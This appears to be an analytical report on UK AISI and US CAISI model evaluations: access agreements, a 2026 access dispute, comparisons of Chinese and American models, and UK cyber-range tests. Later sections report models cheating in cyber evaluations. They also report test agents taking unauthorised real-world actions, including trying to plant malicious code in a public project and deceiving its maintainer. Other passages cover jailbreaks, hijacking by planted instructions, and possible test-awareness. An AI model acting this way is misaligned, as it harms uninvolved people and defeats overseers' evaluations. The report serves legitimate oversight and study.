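For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April of that year. It concluded that evaluations seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity better than the interests of regulators or the public. Developers controlled access, so evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get it. Developers could also choose which tests to run, and their commercial interests led them to favour tests of performance and of problems that might embarrass them.

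Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were. The interviewees were also describing the whole field, including companies' tests of their own models, when the government institutes were only months old. The study is better evidence about incentives than about how UK AISI works now.

The researchers also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. This can happen without dishonesty, because a small change made after the test can override a safety feature. An institute can guard against it by repeating a few of its tests on launch day.

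In May 2023 Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the British government test their models before release. They agreed to "early or priority access", but according to TIME nobody had settled what that meant in practice. British officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine how the models worked inside. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request because officials decided it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies.

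The two sides then compromised over secrecy. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests on their servers or make testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

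Irving is probably right about general laboratory skill. But a model may have less information about a rare pathogen than about a common one, and its safeguards may treat questions about the two differently. The terms of access therefore added an assumption to the test, and readers need to know this to judge the result.

Less is public about the current terms. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that the British agreements were still voluntary and provided for access before deployment. The American institute has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and has since added other companies. US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some evidence of what American companies now provide. It compares that Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had their system-level safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers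 can't get these versions.

Neither government seems to have published the full terms of a testing agreement. An outsider would most want to know how much notice and time the testers get, whether the developer can ask for cuts to a report, and how either side can end the arrangement. A government could disclose these terms without revealing anything about a model.

### Whether voluntary access works better than compulsion

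The main argument for voluntary access is that it has produced findings quickly. In 2024, the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They got past its safeguards and found it better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. If they had relied on a legal demand, Anthropic could have disputed its scope until the model was out of date, or provided only what the demand required.

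The institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings. In 2026 it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The EU's powers to demand access are too new to show whether compulsion would be slower. The argument also leaves out tests that never happened because a developer declined a voluntary request. Outsiders may never learn of such a refusal, whereas a dispute over a legal demand leaves a record. Irving acknowledged the pressure on the institute when he told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

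The institute could keep asking for co-operation and use a legal power only after a refusal. Developers would find it awkward to object to such a power on principle, since Anthropic told MPs in October 2026 that "governments must set the rules", and OpenAI made a similar statement, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

### The 2026 dispute over access

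A British law might not have helped in September 2026, when the American government may have been the obstacle. That June, the United States had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of Britain losing access to the newest models, according to a Russian-language summary of its coverage, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

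Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI. Jones (2026) noted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The newspaper relied on unnamed British officials, some of whom suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for the exclusion. Anthropic declined to comment.

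The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also confirmed the earlier test of GPT-6 Astra.

The letter makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings on Mythos 5, because the company had excluded every other foreign body too. It also gave a committee a direct answer about access to a named model, which ministers had refused to give MPs in January. But de Zoete did not explain why Anthropic had excluded foreign bodies.

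On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, again from unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro when it published its story.

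If the official was right about the policy, it is unclear how UK AISI came to test Astra before its release. The American testers may have gone first, in which case the British institute would have less time with each model but would not necessarily lose access.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. A Press Association story carried by LBC called this a reversal of a White House ban after lobbying by Narayan. That goes further than the government has on the record, because ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The announcement also does not prove that the institute had got the new Anthropic and OpenAI models, since Gemini is made by Google, which was not one of the companies in Politico's report. Narayan said he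 was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan's caution was justified. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024 that Britain could make access to models a condition of doing business there, in a market of nearly 70 million people. This might work on a reluctant company, but not on one whose own government had forbidden it to share the model, because that company could obey both governments only by leaving the British market. Britain would also need an agreement with the United States limiting the delay for allied testers. Until Britain has one, UK AISI should publish the date it received each model, so that readers can see whether it had weeks or only days to test.

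### How the American institute tested Chinese models

US CAISI has easier access to American models, but it also has a mandate to help American companies compete. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. The first major evaluation followed on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how the testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The main findings were:

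- **Capability:** the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
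- **Jailbreaks:** with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **State narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes US CAISI, drew a broader conclusion. In a statement published with the findings, he called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed that phrase to the evaluation itself.

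The evaluation does not support such a general claim about foreign AI, since it tested no models from France, Canada or South Korea. Even if all the scores were correct, the statement would give foreign readers reason to doubt the institute's motives. The announcement also listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, although adoption measures commercial success rather than safety.

The choice of comparison affected the result on cost. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the figure beneath it was for only one U.S. model.

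### Measuring agreement with state narratives

The test of state narratives is the most open to dispute. NIST's announcement gives a ratio without the rates behind it, so "four times as many" could mean 4% compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%.

A later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more informative. In December 2025 US CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers go along with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation and warned against comparing the two sets of scores.

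A company building a product in English would learn from these figures that it has less to worry about than one building in Chinese. But the institute called the score a measure of censorship, and repeating a government's claims is different from refusing to discuss them. Somebody also had to decide which claims counted as party talking points and, in the DeepSeek test, which were misleading.

The measure is also one-sided, because it shows how often GPT-5 repeats Beijing's claims but not Washington's. This doesn't make the result false, and people have good reason to want to know whether a model repeats a one-party state's propaganda. But the score can't show that one country's models are less politically biased than another's. To test that, the institute would have to ask every model about the favoured narratives of several governments, including its own, and let people from outside those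 countries choose the questions.

### An eight-month gap

US CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

The testers put each model on a single scale, using a method borrowed from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability:

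*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute then converted ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of completing a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

A single overall score can hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for Opus. On a set of hacking challenges it scored 32% (a figure partly estimated from a sample of the tasks), compared with 46% for Opus and 71% for GPT-5.5. The institute gave equal weight to five subjects. DeepSeek took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, and did poorly on both, so those two results counted heavily. A university that wanted help with mathematics could reasonably weight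 the subjects differently and find a smaller gap.

The institute has a fairly good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. It says it committed itself to the set of benchmarks beforehand. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek also trailed Opus, by 46% to 63%, on a partly secret reasoning test from an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. DeepSeek's better results on public benchmarks may be due to contamination.

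However, the only evidence outsiders have of the earlier commitment is the institute's own statement. In future, the institute could prove such a commitment by filing a dated list with another country's institute. Even then, an evaluator could choose in advance the subjects in which its own country's models were known to be strong.

The institute also published a result that didn't support Lutnick's argument. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. This time the institute explained how it had chosen the American model. It ruled out any that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

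### Later tests

The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was even more balanced. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused a task that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones. US CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

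The comparison of safeguards still needs care. The testers used the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on. They downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, presumably without any filters that Z.ai applies to its own service, and acknowledged that this service might give different results. Their method is right for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but less useful to a business considering buying Z.ai's service.

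Neither the DeepSeek V4 evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 report includes a score for state narratives. The institute has not said whether it dropped the measure or just left it out of these two reports.

That month US CAISI also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark for building exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It produced no exploits of the most serious kind in 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. The two institutes called the work preliminary and said that Kimi's overall hacking score rested on this one benchmark. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in US CAISI's own report earlier that month, and the institutes did not explain the difference. It is too small to change the ranking, but institutes that publish a joint report should reconcile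 its figures with earlier ones.

A joint test is a useful but incomplete check. UK AISI has no remit to promote American models, but it relies on the US government's goodwill for access to them.

Chinese evaluators have a similar problem with their own country's companies. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine medium risk. It has found serious weaknesses in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. US CAISI may be tempted to protect American companies in the same way, because it needs OpenAI's and Anthropic's co-operation but not DeepSeek's. Once American models are released, it should publish reports on them that are as detailed as its reports on Chinese models.

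### Who should develop and run which tests

No evaluator is independent of everyone, so it makes sense to divide the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four possible developers of a test: a government institute alone, an institute working with contractors, an outside group paid by the institute, and the AI company itself.

They would choose between these in two steps. The first is to ask who is capable of the work, given the skills, money, security clearance and access to models that it requires. The second is to ask which of the capable candidates would be fastest and sufficiently independent. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they also ask whether a public body would notice a bad test. They work through three examples:

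- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** The work may need classified information and deep access to the model, so government institutes should develop the test themselves.
- **Help for novices from public information about biology.** A human uplift study needs expertise but few secrets. Governments should pay several outside groups to develop tests, and might require companies to develop some that others can check.
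- **Misuse in cyber-attacks, tested through ordinary access.** Plenty of people outside government have the skills, so the answer is the same.

Outside groups have conflicts of interest too, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to judge them leniently. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access for these groups, which would also let officials see the contracts. They want governments to consider accrediting good evaluators and temporarily taking on some of their legal liability. Some of these researchers work for organisations that develop evaluations, including Apollo Research and UK AISI, so they know the subject well but have a stake in how governments divide the work.

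American officials have begun to try related arrangements. NIST lists a research agreement between US CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. This technology could let outsiders test a model without seeing a company's secrets. US CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. Governments could use their purchasing power to get better access, since a company that wants a contract has a reason to accept a longer test.

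The proposal's weakness is that it counts independence among the advantages of government institutes, but refers only to independence from AI companies and says little about a government's own interest in the result. It also suggests that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop and run the most critical tests for other countries. After September 2026, those other countries would be unwise to accept this arrangement without a written guarantee that they would see the results.

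A body with a mandate to promote one country's models shouldn't be the only one to compare them with a rival's. The Network could ask an institute outside both the United States and China, such as Singapore's, to choose the benchmarks and repeat a sample of the tests. It could start with DeepSeek V4 and gpt-oss, because anyone can download those models without permission from a company or a government.

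## A worked assessment of the UK institute's 2026 cyber evaluations

In April 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. The tests make a good worked example because the institute reported them in some detail, they had practical consequences, and a later test in the same programme went badly wrong.

### The simulated attacks

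In some of the tests, called "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden item. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

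The institute acknowledged that the network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and that the model incurred no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the institute warned readers not to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

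By December the institute had a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took it over.

### Three out of ten

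Ten attempts is a small sample. By Wilson's formula, three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60%. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps the first.

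Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the newer version was better, and a direct comparison is not much more decisive. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, ten for each version, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about 37% of the time. A minister who concluded from the two reports that the model's skill had doubled in a month would be going well beyond the evidence.

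The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

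The wide interval also matters less to someone defending a network than it might seem, because an attacker can keep trying. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the failed attempts go unnoticed, as they did in the simulation, where nobody was monitoring the network.

### Who could check the result

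Ministers could read everything about the April tests and question the staff. For anyone else, the evidence is thin. A parliamentary hearing on these tests: not found. An outside scientist who reran any of them: not found. ("Not found" means that there seems to be no public evidence of something, which may still have happened.)

Researchers could read the institute's paper describing the simulated network, but they could not repeat the test without access to the model. They could still compare the result with other public evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled such evidence about Mythos Preview after sceptics suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating. A comparison can show that one result is out of line with the rest, but it can't reveal a mistake in how the institute ran its test.

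In the December test, a set-up error gave the models more access to the simulated network than the institute intended, which made the attack easier. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the error, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding it, so this assessment rates the evaluations as weak on outside checking.

### What the institute disclosed

The institute's disclosure was good. It named the model in the month Anthropic announced it, gave the number of attempts and the token budget, compared the model with several others, and reported the simulation the model failed. The hospital administrator from the earlier sections could have used the report, because a small clinic may well have a weakly defended network and the institute told organisations like hers to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs.

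Specialists would have wanted more detail, starting with confidence intervals, which the report lacks. It shows the range between a model's best and worst attempts, but not how many steps the model completed in each of the ten attempts, which would let outsiders work out how uncertain the average of 22 steps was. It also doesn't give the number of capture-the-flag exercises behind the 73% figure or explain how the institute arrived at its estimate of 20 hours for a person.

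The April report also does not mention whether staff had checked the three successful attempts for cheating. This omission became more important on 21 July, when, according to AISI's list of publications, the institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff may have checked the three attempts, but readers need to know whether they did.

The institute was more thorough in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats, including that the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections were off, and that no security team was watching. The institute also noted that few real organisations have a network like the simulated one, which used no cloud services.

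### Who chose the standard

The institute's staff appear to have made most of the choices. They started the model inside the network, gave it no human partner, and counted only a complete takeover as solving the simulation. These choices are reasonable for measuring what a model can do alone, but they don't show whether an amateur could use the model to get into a clinic, which is what the administrator asked. The institute did not measure help to a human attacker in December either.

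It also set no public threshold. The April report doesn't indicate whether one success in ten would have been alarming, or what anyone should have done about nine. This fits the institute's view that it supplies evidence and others make decisions, but it means people decide what a result signifies after seeing it. In December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That was probably sound advice, but it was a significant demand to base on a simulation, and nobody seems to have said beforehand which result would justify it.

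Engadget also reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The prediction was wrong, but it gave readers some idea of how surprising the result was. The verdict on the standard is mixed because the institute explained what it measured much better than why that measure, or any particular score, should matter.

### Who was consulted

Experts had a growing role. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the institute built its harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security design. In April the institute acknowledged that its simulations lacked defences, and by December it had added some, so it does respond to at least its own criticism.

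We found no evidence that the institute consulted clinics, small businesses or anyone else likely to suffer an attack. These people know things that would improve the test, such as how long a clinic goes without installing updates and who watches its network at night. We rate consultation as good for experts but weak for the people exposed to the risk.

### Who had leverage

Anthropic could have refused access, and in September it did withhold a later model, Mythos 5.1. We did not find the terms on which it shared Mythos Preview, how much time the testers had, or whether the company could ask for changes to the report.

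An alarming result might have suited the developer, although the usual concern is that a dependent evaluator will be too lenient. A company that says its model is too powerful to release gains credibility when a government agrees, and an institute that finds new dangers has a stronger claim on public money. There is no evidence that these incentives influenced the tests, and the institute's careful account of the limitations counts against it. But the terms of access are not public, so an outsider has to judge from the tone of the report, and the verdict on leverage is therefore weak.

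| Question | Verdict on the evaluations | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Who could check the result? | Weak | Security-cleared outsiders rerun a sample of the attempts and publish a statement; MPs can see the full results in confidence |
| What did the institute disclose? | Good | Better still with the steps completed in each attempt, margins of error, checks for cheating and a list of what it withheld; worse if it stopped naming models |
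| Who chose the standard? | Mixed | Before the next test, the institute states which result would lead to a warning, to whom, and why |
| Who was consulted? | Good for experts, weak for those at risk | People who run small networks comment on the design, and the institute publishes its reply |
| Who had leverage? | Weak | The institute publishes the terms of access, the days and staff hours it had, and any changes the developer requested |

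### When the testing affected real people

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents taking part in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. To see the most the agents could do, the institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

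The institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

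The institute stressed that the overwhelming majority of the runs had gone as intended. That is true of all seven models together, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Putting confidence intervals on these figures would be a mistake because the runs were not independent, as some agents used material that an earlier one had left behind.

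### What the institute owed them

In this incident, the institute, a public body, unintentionally exposed the software maintainer to a dangerous model. It therefore cannot defend itself as a purely advisory body, which would not need the consent of everyone its advice might affect.

People in that position were owed reasonable precautions, a prompt warning, an honest account, somewhere to complain, and a review by someone other than the institute.

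The precautions were inadequate, as the institute largely admitted. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions were faulty, so agents wrongly believed they could not complete the task within its limits. The institute had announced its findings about cheating only a week before it discovered the incident. Cheating in a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it was a warning that models might not stay within the rules.

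The institute gave warning reasonably fast once it knew. It stopped the runs within an hour, and before publishing its report on 4 August it told GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, worked with it to notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". That is fair about its response after the discovery, but the actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the discovery, and a maintainer outside the institute rejected the malicious code.

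The institute gave an honest and detailed account, publishing a 35-page technical report as well as a summary and listing its own mistakes. Its description of the behaviour as something it had surfaced "in a controlled evaluation" was less convincing, because the institute had not controlled the evaluation well enough.

We found no complaints procedure, offer of compensation, or chance for the affected people to comment on the report, and the summary contains no apology. Perhaps nobody lost anything that money could repair, but the people the agents tried to deceive had to spend time dealing with an experiment they had never agreed to join.

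### The pause and the new safeguards

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. In August it promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

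The pause was the right decision, even though developers went on releasing models while the institute was doing fewer of the tests that matter most. Some evidence suggests that the institute has changed its practice. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and in September it published a study, done entirely in simulation, of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out similar unauthorised attacks.

Outside confirmation is harder to find. The NCSC supported the security work, and its chief technology officer had warned in August that relying on detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough, according to an NCSC statement. The NCSC has the expertise to judge the new safeguards, but it is not an independent reviewer because it helps the institute design its tests and both belong to the same government.

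The institute said in August that it intended to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. No published METR review of the British incident had been found by early December, four months later. OpenAI had a similar incident in July and had published METR's review of it by around the start of September, when ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* appeared. METR may have been busy, since Anthropic was planning to use it too, but a public body should not be slower than a company to let outsiders examine its mistakes. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models, a suspicion that an internal report can do little to dispel.

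The institute investigated the model further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. The investigators found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems. The investigators recommended that evaluators take such behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

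Anthropic did its own analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. It is a good sign that the institute will publicly disagree with a company it depends on for access. But both investigations focused on the model, and the institute's own decisions need outside scrutiny just as much.

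ITPro reports that Anthropic will require outside testers of its models to commit to practices that include continuous monitoring and isolated test systems without internet access. We found no information on whether these rules apply to the British institute. The precautions are sensible, but it would be better if an independent body wrote them, because a company that sets its testers' conditions could use them to restrict what the testers find.

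The government may partly address this by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October Narayan promised amendments that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses and ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The details are unsettled, and a reporting duty that covered companies but exempted the government's own testers would not have applied to this incident.

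### How this compares with Rost's ratings

Before the incident, Rost had graded UK AISI as strained on legitimacy and adequate on accountability, two of the six questions he asked about each arrangement. He set out the indicators for every grade in an appendix. The institute's worst grade was "failing", because it could not make a developer correct or withdraw a model.

Under Rost's indicators, legitimacy is strained when the public reasoning behind decisions has significant gaps or when their democratic basis is disputed. The cyber evaluations support that grade. Rost was mostly concerned with how ministers created the institute and changed its purpose, but the main weaknesses in these tests were that staff set no public threshold and apparently did not consult the people most likely to be attacked.

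Rost's accountability grade is harder to accept after the events of July. He rates an arrangement as adequate if information, debate and judgement are all present with only minor gaps, and as strained if at least one is substantially impaired, for instance because information depends on self-reporting. Nearly everything the public knows about the incident comes from the institute itself. Ministers could have imposed consequences, but the minister responded publicly by praising the institute. "Strained" now looks like the better grade by Rost's own indicators.

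There is a case for leaving the grade at adequate. The institute disclosed its failures within a week, paused its work and changed its methods, and a published METR review would supply much of the missing outside scrutiny. Rost was also grading the whole institution, of which this programme is only one part.

Rost graded alone and accepts that another rater could reasonably reach different grades, especially near the line between adequate and strained. He names three grades as particularly close calls, and UK AISI's accountability is not among them. He wants independent raters to repeat the exercise. A second opinion that differs on one grade identifies what the raters should examine first, though it doesn't show which grade is right. Here, the question is whether a body that reports on itself honestly, but that nobody has yet checked, has been held to account.
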